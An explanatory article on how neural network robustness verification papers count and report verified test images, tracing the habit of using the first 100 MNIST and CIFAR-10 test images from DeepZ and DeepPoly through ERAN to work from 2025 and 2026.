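# The first hundred test images in neural network robustness verification

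## What does a robustness verification paper count?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as it should. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), the property researchers study most is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the output. Ordinary networks are not very robust. Someone who knows a network's weights can often find a slight change to a picture that turns a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists close to a given picture.

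A paper about a new verifier typically reports the percentage of selected test images that the verifier proved robust. Often these are the first 100 images in the test file, a practice that goes back to DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, and ERAN, the software package that includes it. The percentage depends on several choices that results tables seldom state.

### The images and the allowed change

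Most of the images come from two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 28 × 28 grey pixels and a label from 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists ten classes, from airplane to truck, and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, exactly 1,000 from each class. A network receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072, because each colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The files store these numbers as integers from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1.

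The *perturbation radius*, written ε, sets how close an image must be to a given picture. It is the largest change allowed to each pixel, usually expressed as a fraction of the pixel range. All pixels may change at once and independently, as long as none changes by more than ε. This way of measuring distance is called the L∞ norm. Other norms exist, but the figures discussed here use this one. With ε = 0.1, every pixel of an MNIST digit can become lighter or darker by up to about 25 of the 255 grey levels. Papers on CIFAR-10 often write the radius in 255ths, so 2/255 allows a change of up to two levels in either direction.

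Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. They tested a large MNIST network at radii (ε) from 0.1 to 0.3 but a large CIFAR-10 network at only 0.006 and 0.008, because much smaller changes can make CIFAR-10 networks misclassify images. The percentage of images proved robust is close to meaningless without its ε. On the MNIST network, DeepPoly proved 97% of images at ε = 0.1, 78% at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3.

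Now the property itself. Write $x_0$ for the original image, $y_0$ for its correct label and $F(x)$ for the label that the network gives to an image $x$. The network has *local robustness* at $x_0$ if

$$F(x) = y_0 \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ at every pixel } i.$$

The word "local" matters: the formula covers the neighbourhood of one image and implies nothing about any other digit or photograph.

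The original image $x_0$ belongs to its own neighbourhood, so a misclassified image can never count as robust if the formula uses the correct label, as it does in *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020). Albarghouthi instead requires only that $F(x)$ match $F(x_0)$, the network's output on the unchanged image. A network that labels a certain 7 as a 1, and keeps doing so under every small change, meets Albarghouthi's condition but not the one in *SoK*.

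### One image through a verifier

For a handwritten 7 and ε = 0.1, the evaluation first runs the network on the unaltered image. If the network classifies it as a 1, there is nothing to verify. If the network classifies it as a 7, the image is a *candidate image* and goes to the verifier.

Trying out all the allowed changes is hopeless. Singh and colleagues point out that even with only two permitted values per pixel, an MNIST image has $2^{784}$ variants, a number with 237 digits. Verifiers therefore reason about the whole neighbourhood at once. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score, so the verifier has to show that the score for 7 stays on top everywhere. Li and colleagues state this as a minimisation. With $f(x)_k$ for the score of class $k$, the worst-case margin of the correct class over a rival class $y'$ is

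$$\mathcal{M}(y_0, y') = \min_x \; \big( f(x)_{y_0} - f(x)_{y'} \big) \quad \text{over all } x \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_0.$$

With ten classes there are nine rivals and nine margins. If all nine are positive, no allowed change can alter the label.

How does a program bound a margin without visiting every image? Singh and colleagues work through a toy case: an "image" of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each free to take any value from −1 to 1, and a network with two classes, A and B. The network computes

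$$p = \max(0,\, a+b), \qquad q = \max(0,\, a-b)$$
$$r = \max(0,\, p+q), \qquad s = \max(0,\, p-q)$$
$$\text{score}_A = r + s + 1, \qquad \text{score}_B = s$$

The operation max(0, ·), called the ReLU, is very common in neural networks. DeepPoly propagates the ranges of $a$ and $b$ through these lines in order. Both $a+b$ and $a-b$ lie between −2 and 2, so each of the first two ReLUs may be on or off, and its graph has a kink in the middle of the range. DeepPoly replaces the kinked graph with one straight line below it and one above it; for $p$ these are 0 and $(a+b)/2 + 1$. Straight lines are easy to carry from layer to layer, but they admit some values that the real network can never produce.

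At the output, DeepPoly finds that the score of A lies between 1 and 5.5 and the score of B between 0 and 2. These ranges alone don't prove that A wins, because B's highest possible score exceeds A's lowest by 1. But both scores contain $s$, which cancels when B's score is subtracted from A's, leaving $r + 1$. DeepPoly bounds this difference directly and finds that it lies between 1 and 4, so A wins for every allowed pair of pixels. The upper bound is loose (a check by hand gives a true maximum of 3), but the proof only requires the lower bound to be positive.

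A real run can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the image robust, as here. It may disprove robustness with a *counterexample*, an image within ε that the network labels wrongly, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Or it may leave the image undecided because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. ERAN, which ETH Zurich develops, prints "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" and "Failed" for these outcomes, and a separate error message if the network misclassified the original image.

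The meaning of an undecided image depends on the verifier. An *incomplete verifier*, such as DeepPoly, computes a lower bound on each margin rather than the margin itself. A positive bound proves that the margin is positive. A negative bound may mean that the network is fragile at this image, or only that the bound is loose, as with the overlapping ranges in the toy case.

A *complete verifier* would settle every image if given unlimited time. It typically splits the problem into cases, such as a certain ReLU being on or off, until the bounds in each case are tight enough to decide. The number of cases can double with every ReLU. Li and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method stays fast on large networks.

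The results of complete verifiers also include undecided images, because running time is limited. An image that a verifier leaves undecided after one minute may well get a proof after ten. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a tool whose developers claim it is complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a timeout.

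### From single answers to a table entry

Three counts turn these answers into a percentage. N is the number of images that the authors evaluate. C is the number of candidate images among them, the ones that the network classifies correctly before any change. V is the number that the verifier proves robust. Because a misclassified image cannot be robust, V is never larger than C, and C is never larger than N. Two ratios are in use:

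$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{V}{N}, \qquad \text{verified share of candidates} = \frac{V}{C}.$$

Here is an invented example. A network and a verifier go through 100 images with the following result.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any change | 20 |
| Proved robust | 48 |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 22 |
| Undecided | 10 |

Here the network classifies C = 80 of N = 100 images correctly, and the verifier proves V = 48 of those 80 candidates robust. Certified accuracy is V/N, or 48%. The verified share of candidates is V/C, or 60%; ERAN prints this ratio. A column heading like "% verified" could describe either figure. Certified accuracy equals the verified share multiplied by the network's ordinary accuracy, C/N (60% × 80% = 48%).

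Both ratios lump the 22 refuted images together with the 10 undecided ones. The network fails on the 22, which no better verifier can change, but the 10 may be undecided because of the verifier's limitations, so the network is robust on somewhere between 48 and 58 of the 100 images. The annual competition scores the two groups differently. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Finding counterexamples therefore raises a verifier's score in the competition but not its V/N or V/C.

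Published tables sometimes give enough information to recover all the counts. ETH Zurich lists results for PRIMA, a later and more precise method within ERAN, on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.026. The network classifies 960 of the first 1,000 test images correctly, and PRIMA proves 510 of them robust. An attack (a program that searches for adversarial examples) found none for 842 of the candidates, which the table lists as an upper bound. So 118 candidates have known counterexamples, and 332 are undecided. Certified accuracy is 51%, but the share of the 1,000 images that are both correctly classified and robust could be anywhere from 51% to 84%.

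This also means that V measures a network and a verifier together. Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly and an older verifier, DeepZ, on the same medium-sized MNIST network with ε = 0.01. DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties and DeepZ proved 46%. The network was equally robust both times, so the 23-point difference comes entirely from how tightly each verifier bounds the margins. That comparison is usually the purpose of such a paper. As a measure of the network's robustness, either number is only a lower bound.

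### What is exact and what is an estimate

A proof about one image needs no error bar. If a sound verifier proves a 7 robust at ε = 0.1, the label holds for all of the infinitely many images in that neighbourhood. This needs a small qualification because the mathematics uses real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues describe how earlier editions of the competition let counterexamples exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the limits exactly. An image very close to the boundary between two labels can still get a different label when different software runs the network, regardless of how many images were tested.

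"48 of these 100 images" is a count, as reliable as the 48 proofs behind it. But hardly any readers care about those particular hundred digits. They take the 48% as a statement about the whole test set of 10,000, or about digits the network has not yet seen, and for either purpose it is an estimate. Its accuracy depends on how the hundred images were chosen. If they were drawn at random, standard statistics gives the likely size of the error. If they are the first hundred in the file, one has to argue separately that the order of the file is as good as random.

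How the test images are selected can also change what the percentage measures. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2025 competition that uses CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255 and two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Its designers removed the test images for which an attack found an adversarial example, then those that a simple verifier could easily prove, and kept a random 100 of the remainder for each network. A tool that proves 30 of those 100 scores 30%, but that score is almost no use for estimating the share of ordinary CIFAR-10 images on which the network is robust.

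## Where did the first hundred images come from, and who still uses them?

DeepPoly popularized testing on the first 100 images of a test set, but the same group at ETH Zurich had already done this in 2018 with an earlier verifier, DeepZ. The main evaluations of three slightly older verifiers did not rely on the first 100 images.

### Verifiers before DeepZ

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested the complete verifier of that name without using any images. They used 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. For local robustness, they picked five arbitrary inputs to one of these networks, tried five radii on each, and reported a result for each combination rather than a percentage. At the first input, for instance, Reluplex found counterexamples at radii of 0.05 and above and proved robustness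 at 0.025 and 0.01. Katz and colleagues expected robustness to differ between inputs, and concluded that users would have to set an acceptable radius for each one.

AI2, the incomplete verifier on which DeepZ builds, produced percentages for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its developers selected ten images from each dataset and tried six radii on each image, for a total of 60 properties per dataset. At any one radius, each image counted for ten percentage points, but this was still enough to distinguish methods whose results differed widely. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, a crude way of tracking pixel ranges proved 11 of the 60 properties and a more precise one proved 43.

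The number 100 appears in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng and colleagues, 2018), which tested Fast-Lin, another incomplete verifier, on 100 random test images and skipped misclassified ones. For each image, Fast-Lin searches for the largest ε at which a proof succeeds, and the paper reports the average of these values, whereas most later papers fix ε and count the successful proofs. On a tiny MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, the average was 0.031 when the verifier had to rule out one randomly chosen wrong label. Reluplex, which is exact but far slower, found a true average of 0.078.

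Fast-Lin's evaluation used a sample of 100 images before DeepZ appeared, but those images were drawn at random. Anyone repeating such an experiment on the same images needs either the list of images or the program and random seed that produced it.

### DeepZ and DeepPoly

In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), the paper that introduced DeepZ, Singh, Gehr and colleagues "selected the first 100 images from the test set of each data set" and then assigned a set of radii to every image. In their description of the experiments, they don't explain why they started at the beginning of the test set, why they stopped at 100, or what happened to images that a network misclassified.

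DeepZ is therefore the earliest of these four verifiers with a first-hundred slice. An earlier case may well exist elsewhere, because reading from the top of a file is an obvious choice for a quick test.

That paper used the hundred images to evaluate ten network architectures, with 610 to 88,500 hidden units and a limit of ten minutes per run. The abstract ends with the example of a "verification accuracy" of 97% on the largest network at ε = 0.1, but omits that the figure comes from a hundred images. To compare DeepZ with older tools, Singh and colleagues ran AI2 and Fast-Lin themselves on a small MNIST network. DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's percentages and was up to 2.5 times as fast, while AI2 proved fewer properties and took longer. All three programs were tested on the same properties, so the samples used in the older papers didn't affect the comparison.

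The DeepPoly paper followed in January 2019. Singh and colleagues again used the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, this time stating that they considered only the correctly classified ones. They again gave no reason for choosing the first 100, and the only documented precedent was DeepZ. They did give sources for their network designs. The smaller fully connected ones came from the work on AI2, the larger ones from Fast-Lin, and the convolutional ones from DiffAI, a method for training networks that are easier to verify.

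Even that paper didn't use the first hundred images for every experiment. DeepPoly can also handle rotations, which requires splitting the range of angles into many small pieces. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this on one handwritten 3, which they proved robust to every rotation between −45 and 65 degrees combined with very small pixel changes.

On a large MNIST network, the DeepPoly paper reports 97%, 79% and 37% for DeepZ at its three radii, with average running times of 5, 7 and 17 seconds. The DeepZ paper reports the same percentages and times. Running times rarely match this closely, so the group probably reused its old measurements instead of running DeepZ again. That is reasonable if both verifiers are tested on the same images, which a fixed set ensures. If each paper had drawn its own random hundred, part of any difference between the verifiers' results could have come from the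 draw.

"The first 100 test images" also identifies the sample completely, with no seed or list to publish. That may have been the reason for choosing it, but neither paper gives this reason when describing its setup.

### The images in ERAN's data folder

After DeepZ and DeepPoly, the slice became part of ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks* (ERAN), software that includes both methods. According to its documentation, ERAN's "data" folder contains the first 100 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. ERAN's developers ask anyone who wants to compare a new method with AI2 to use ERAN as the baseline instead.

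In the first example in ERAN's documentation, the user runs a command with four settings: a network file, a value of ε, a method such as DeepZ, and the name of the dataset. ERAN then goes through the 100 MNIST test images one by one. None of the four settings controls which images from the dataset are used, so a user who changes nothing gets the first hundred.

The same page offers more than 60 networks for download, along with a table of percentages for DeepZ and DeepPoly. The DeepZ figures of 97%, 79% and 37% appear there for a third time. A research group with a new verifier could get the networks, the images and the two baselines from one place and put its own percentage next to the published ones.

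The habit could plausibly have spread this way, but the evidence is circumstantial, because a researcher can choose the first 100 images without ever opening ERAN's data folder. A statement in a paper that its images came from that folder would be stronger evidence.

### The first thousand, and a borrowed random hundred

ETH Zurich itself later moved to using more test images. For PRIMA, the more precise method that the group published in 2022, it lists results on eleven networks, and the "Data subset" column reads "first 1000" for nine of them. Those 1,000 images include the first 100, and each image now changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one.

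Other papers also reused the longer slice. In 2020, researchers outside the ETH group tested their verifier, OptC2V, on seven of ERAN's networks, using the first 1,000 test images except the misclassified ones. They kept the radii from the evaluation of kPoly, an earlier ETH method, and copied kPoly's published counts into their own results table, which only makes sense if both verifiers ran on the same images. On the small MNIST network where PRIMA proves 510 images robust, DeepPoly proved 160, OptC2V 429 and kPoly 441. These four numbers from different years are comparable because the network, the radius and the thousand images stayed the same.

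For the other two networks in the PRIMA list, both trained on CIFAR-10, ETH Zurich instead reused 100 random images from the evaluation of a competing verifier, Beta-CROWN. The documentation for ERAN gives a command for running it on these images. PRIMA proved 50 of the 100 robust on one network and 43 on the other.

Both networks classify all 100 of these images correctly. Two other CIFAR-10 networks in the same table get only 630 and 631 of the first 1,000 right, so the borrowed random sample of 100 was almost certainly drawn from images that the networks were already known to classify correctly, rather than from the whole test set.

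The borrowed sample also shows that everyone can use the same fixed set of images without taking the first ones in the file. Once someone has drawn a sample and published it, it is as repeatable as the first-hundred slice, but a list of the chosen images has to be distributed with the software.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Seven recent works show that the first hundred test images are still in use, alongside several other ways of choosing images. Seven works are too few to show how common each choice is across the field.

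The clearest case is *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which studies how much certified robustness changes when researchers train the same kind of network again with a different random seed. It uses ten networks for MNIST and ten for a second dataset, JPL. A current verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks each network on the first 100 inputs of the test partition, with a limit of five minutes per property, in a setup based on the 2025 verification competition.

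This paper does give a reason for using test images, which is to avoid data leakage. A network tends to do better on images it has learned from, so test images give a fairer result than training images. But this doesn't explain the choice of the first hundred, since any hundred images from the test file would have served equally well. Nor did it fully prevent leakage, because the test images had a small influence on the networks: training stopped once accuracy on the test set reached a chosen threshold (99.4% for MNIST).

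*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a similarly worded rule, taking the first 100 correctly classified test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. It tests other kinds of changes to the images, such as shearing, and gives the verifier 20 minutes per image. The verifier certified 76 of the 100 images at a shear strength of 0.1, but only 4 at 0.2.

The two wordings select different images. DeepPoly's developers stopped at image 100 and kept those the network classified correctly, perhaps 95 on a good MNIST network. The 2025 rule is to continue until there are 100 correctly classified images, which would take about 160 images for a CIFAR-10 network that is right 63% of the time. Two networks that make different mistakes would also get different sets of 100, so "the first 100 correctly classified images" is a shared set only for tests on the same network.

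Other papers use random samples. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) draws 100 images at random from the test set for each configuration, then verifies the correctly classified ones. The radii include some near the point where proofs begin to fail and some so extreme that every image gets the same result. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) uses 1,000 random MNIST images. The paper describes MNIST as 60,000 images, which is the size of the training set alone, so the sample may contain images the networks were trained on.

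Both of these papers use networks from ERAN but test them on new random samples instead of the first hundred images, which shows that the networks can be used without those images. Their percentages can't be compared directly with the figures for DeepPoly or PRIMA, even when the network and radius are the same, because they refer to different images.

In some recent work, 100 is the number of test instances rather than images. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) follows evaluations common with ERAN and OVAL21, another collection of test problems, and lists instances and images separately. One MNIST network has 100 instances from 70 images, and another has 78 from 52. The three CIFAR-10 networks have between 143 and 196 instances each, from 40 to 53 images, so some images must appear more than once. Taking the first MNIST network's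 100 instances for 100 different digits would overstate the number of images by almost half.

Of the seven, *FocusBranch* (2026) reports its image counts in the most detail. It limits how many pixels may change instead of how much each may change. For each network, it gives the number of images evaluated, the number correctly classified, and the number of "candidates" left after removing images with a known adversarial example. In other papers, a candidate normally only has to be correctly classified. *FocusBranch* found the adversarial examples by first running an attack on the test sets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. The three counts show how much of the selection happened before the verifier started.

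At the other extreme, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) tests local robustness on one handwritten 6. It changes the features that the network has computed from the picture, not the pixels. The 6 keeps its label at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 the network can mistake it for a 5. Like the test on five aircraft inputs in the original Reluplex paper, this shows that the method runs, but it uses too few inputs to estimate what percentage are robust.

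The table lists these choices next to the older ones.

| Work | Year | Data | Images used | How chosen, and any reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues (Reluplex) | 2017 | Aircraft advisories | 5 inputs, no images | Arbitrary |
| Weng and colleagues (Fast-Lin) | 2018 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 100 | Random; misclassified images skipped |
| Singh and colleagues (DeepZ) | 2018 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 100 | First in the test set; no reason in the setup |
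| Singh and colleagues (DeepPoly) | 2019 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Up to 100 | Correctly classified ones among the first 100; no reason in the setup |
| ETH Zurich (PRIMA) | 2022 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 or 100 | First 1,000; for two networks, a random 100 from earlier work |
| *Efficient Reachability Analysis* | 2025 | MNIST | 1,000 | Random |
| *Efficient Neural Network Verification* | 2025 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 40 to 70 per network | Follows common ERAN and OVAL21 evaluations |
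| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | 2025 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 100 | First 100 correctly classified |
| *On the Extreme Variance* | 2026 | MNIST, JPL | 100 | First in the test partition; test data used to avoid leakage |
| *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification* | 2026 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Up to 100 per configuration | Correctly classified ones among a random 100 |
| *FocusBranch* | 2026 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Varies by network | Correctly classified, with no known adversarial example |
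| *Conv-Reluplex* | 2026 | MNIST | 1 | A single handwritten 6 |

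## Why do papers verify so few images?

Proving one image robust can take anywhere from under a millisecond to more than a day. At the slow end, a hundred images is as many as most research groups can manage, and sometimes more than they can. Running time explains why the set is small, but not why papers use the first hundred images in the file, since a random hundred would take about as long.

### What a hundred images cost

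*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) timed DeepPoly on ConvSuper, a convolutional MNIST network with about 88,000 neurons. The median time was 271 seconds per image on a 14-core processor. If the mean is close to the median, 100 images take about 7.5 hours and the full test set of 10,000 takes 31 days. The work is easy to divide, but finishing in about a day would take 31 such computers, which is a lot of hardware for one entry in a results table.

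Those figures are for one network at one ε. The verifier has to start again for every new image and network, and usually for every new ε. A proof at ε = 0.3 also holds at 0.2, but if the proof fails at 0.3, the verifier still has to try 0.2. ETH Zurich lists DeepPoly's average times for three large networks at one to three values of ε each, six experiments in all. The averages range from 50 to 400 seconds per image and add up to 1,252 seconds. Running all six experiments would take about 35 hours on 100 images and 145 days on 10,000, or somewhat less because ERAN skips misclassified images.

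When a verifier keeps searching until a time limit, undecided images take the longest because each one uses the whole limit. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* uses a five-minute limit. At a single radius, verifying its ten networks for one dataset could take up to 83 hours on 100 inputs and 347 days on 10,000.

Larger networks take much longer to verify. DeepPoly bounds each layer by tracing it back through all earlier layers to the input. For a network with n layers of at most N neurons, Müller and colleagues put the running time on the order of n²N³. Doubling the number of layers can therefore multiply the time by four, and doubling their width can multiply it by eight.

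In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) found DeepPoly too slow to run on all 100 test images for ResNet18, an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with 558,000 neurons. One image took around 29 hours at ε = 0.002, so all 100 would have taken about four months. At ε = 8/255, one image took around 41 hours.

Their own verifier, BBPoly, summarises blocks of layers so that the tracing can jump over a whole block at once. One version averaged 54 minutes per image at 8/255, so it processed all 46 candidate images among the first hundred in about the time DeepPoly took for one. A quicker version averaged 16 minutes, but would still take about 52 days on the full test set if the share of candidates stayed the same.

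### Incomplete verifiers on graphics processors

For many networks, running time is no longer a reason to verify so few images if an incomplete verifier can run on a graphics processor (GPU). Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly, which performs DeepPoly's analysis on a GPU and proves the same images robust. Its median time on ConvSuper is 266 milliseconds per image, and at that rate 10,000 images would take about 44 minutes. This is roughly 1,000 times faster than the DeepPoly median they list, although they write that the speedup on normally trained networks is at most 250 times.

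At this speed they could run GPUPoly on the full test set for ten networks. They compared it with DeepPoly on six of those, using only the first 500 images. Judging by the medians, DeepPoly needed about two and a half days for those images and would have needed about 53 days for the full test sets. That running time is probably why they stopped at 500, though they don't give a reason.

A network's training can affect verification time more than its size does. GPUPoly took a median of 34.5 milliseconds on a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons, but 397 seconds on a version of ResNet18 with just over half as many neurons, even though the radius for ResNet18 was much smaller. The larger network was trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. Most of its ReLUs stay on or stay off across an image's whole neighbourhood, so GPUPoly can stop tracing them early. The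 ResNet18 was trained on adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes a network harder to attack but not necessarily easier to verify.

At 397 seconds per candidate, verifying the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 38 days, even on a GPU. In a poster also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly is no faster than DeepPoly on networks trained with PGD. None of the six networks in the paper's direct comparison was trained with PGD.

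Medians can also make the total running time look too short. On networks trained to be provably robust, Müller and colleagues found that a few images took orders of magnitude longer than the rest. The median for one such MNIST network is 0.54 milliseconds, and at that rate the full test set would take about five seconds. If one image in a hundred took a second, the total would be about 105 seconds. The 44-minute figure for ConvSuper is more reliable because GPUPoly's times on networks with standard training are roughly normally distributed.

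### Complete verifiers

Complete verifiers remain slow, even on small networks. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) timed the complete verifier MIPVerify on the first 100 test images and compared it with their own complete verifier, BaVerLy, which checks similar images together.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Proved robust / candidates | MIPVerify (hours) | BaVerLy (hours) |
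|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvMed | 5,704 | 0.03 | 98 / 100 | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.1 | 69 / 88 | 27.9 | 19.3 |
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 0.03 | 84 / 92 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| MNIST 6×100 | 600 | 0.03 | 80 / 92 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed | 7,144 | 0.001 | 49 / 50 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

All of these networks are much smaller than ConvSuper, but MIPVerify still needed 94 hours for the five runs. On full test sets, the same runs would take more than a year. Switching to an incomplete verifier can leave robust images unproven. On ConvSmall, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that one based on DeepZ could prove only 56 of the 88 candidates robust, 13 fewer than the complete verifiers.

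Complete verification of a full test set is feasible for some networks trained to be easy to verify. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues report a run of the verifier α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, and those 5% took about 35 days of computing time. The benchmark's description calls complete verification "a major computational bottleneck" for further progress on such networks.

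A shorter time limit saves time without dropping any images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares several methods of training networks for provable robustness. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for one method and from 1,585 to 227 hours for another. The paper describes the saving as more than an order of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of six to seven. The best available trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same. This result may not hold for ordinary networks, on which slow proofs are probably more common.

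### Sharing work between images

Test sets contain many similar pictures, so a verifier could in principle reuse part of its work. BaVerLy handles each class separately and groups images that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It analyses each image alone through the early layers and then verifies the group together, so one successful proof covers every image in the group. If the proof fails, BaVerLy removes an image that may be responsible, checks it separately and continues with the rest.

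On the first hundred images, BaVerLy was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast as MIPVerify. On sets of 100 images from a single class, it was 2.3 times as fast on average and 4.1 times at most, which cut one run from 24 hours to 6. The first hundred are a hard case for BaVerLy because they contain only a few images of each class. Larger sets contain more similar images to group. With 1,000 images instead of 10, the time per image fell by up to a factor of four, though Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured this at a very small ε of 0.00001.

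Another approach, proof sharing, reuses proofs that the verifier has already completed. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), the verifier first builds "templates", regions at a middle layer that it has proved safe. If the bounds for a later problem fit inside a template at that layer, the verifier can finish the proof without analyzing the remaining layers. This is useful when one image leads to many separate problems, for example when an attacker may alter a small patch anywhere in the picture.

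*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time this saves when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. It used only ten images per network, but each image produced 75,000 problems. Without templates, an image took between 5 and 15 minutes on a GPU. With one way of generating the problems, a fixed template strategy made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others, where checking the templates took more time than it saved. The paper's method, FastCert, first tests whether templates are likely to help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy.

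In this setting, the time also depends heavily on how many pixels may change. *FocusBranch* lists a running time of 0.3 seconds for three pixels and 17.8 seconds for five on a network with 512 neurons.

Sharing proofs between different images has sped up verification even less. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report a best speed-up of 1.21 times, after several hours of building the templates. A verifier would have to be a hundred times faster to verify 10,000 images in the time it now takes to verify 100. GPUPoly achieved this speed-up on some networks, but sharing work between images has so far made verification at most about four times faster.

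### Why the first hundred and not a random hundred?

Researchers who can verify only 100 images can still draw them at random, as in the 2018 evaluation of Fast-Lin. Serre and colleagues also used 100 random candidate images from MNIST for one result on their GPUPoly poster, although most of the team worked at ETH Zurich, where using the first 100 test images was already well established.

The table separates the possible reasons for a small set from the reasons for taking the first images.

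| Possible reason | Explains a small set? | Explains the first images? | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Yes | No | Zhong and colleagues state it for not running DeepPoly on all 100; otherwise mostly inferred |
| No random seed or image list to publish | No | Yes | Inferred |
| Easy reproduction of an earlier experiment | Yes, if the earlier set was small | Yes, if it used the first images | Zhong and colleagues state where their images came from; the purpose is inferred |
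| Published baseline figures to reuse | Yes, if the earlier set was small | Yes, if it used the first images | Inferred |
| Keeping training images out | No | No, any test images would do | *On the Extreme Variance* states it |

The BBPoly paper gives direct evidence, which ERAN's data folder alone could not, that at least one outside group adopted the hundred images along with other parts of the DeepPoly experiment. Zhong and colleagues, most of whom worked in Singapore, write that they took their test images from the DeepPoly paper, as well as the radii for their fully connected and convolutional networks.

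Using the first hundred test images takes less computing time than using a random hundred, but only because earlier papers used them. A group that draws a new random hundred also has to run the older verifiers on it, which for DeepPoly takes 7.5 hours on ConvSuper and about four months on ResNet18. With the first hundred, the group can instead copy a published percentage if the network and ε are the same. Running times are harder to copy because they depend on the hardware.

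## Are misclassified images removed before the percentage is taken?

A group that copies a published percentage also needs to know its denominator. In the DeepPoly paper and the ERAN software, the denominator is the number of candidate images, which excludes misclassified ones. The DeepZ paper is unclear on this, and readers can calculate either percentage from the counts in PRIMA's results table. Excluding misclassified images usually raises the percentage by a few points on MNIST, but can raise it from 25% to 86% on CIFAR-10.

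### What the papers and programs count

Singh and colleagues dropped misclassified images from the first hundred test images when evaluating DeepPoly, so their percentages are shares of the images each network classified correctly. They don't list how many images that left for each network. On three fully connected CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.001, DeepPoly proved 65%, 53% and 84% of the properties. If the third network classified 50 of the 100 images correctly, its 84% would be 42 images.

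With this filter, the network's label for each candidate image is the correct one, so it doesn't matter whether a paper defines robustness by the correct label or, as Singh and colleagues do in their introduction, by the label the network gives the original image.

*ERAN*, by the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, also removes misclassified images automatically, so a results table that copies its final ratio gives the share of correctly classified images that ERAN verified. When a proof fails, ERAN searches for an adversarial example, but it keeps the image in the denominator even if it finds one.

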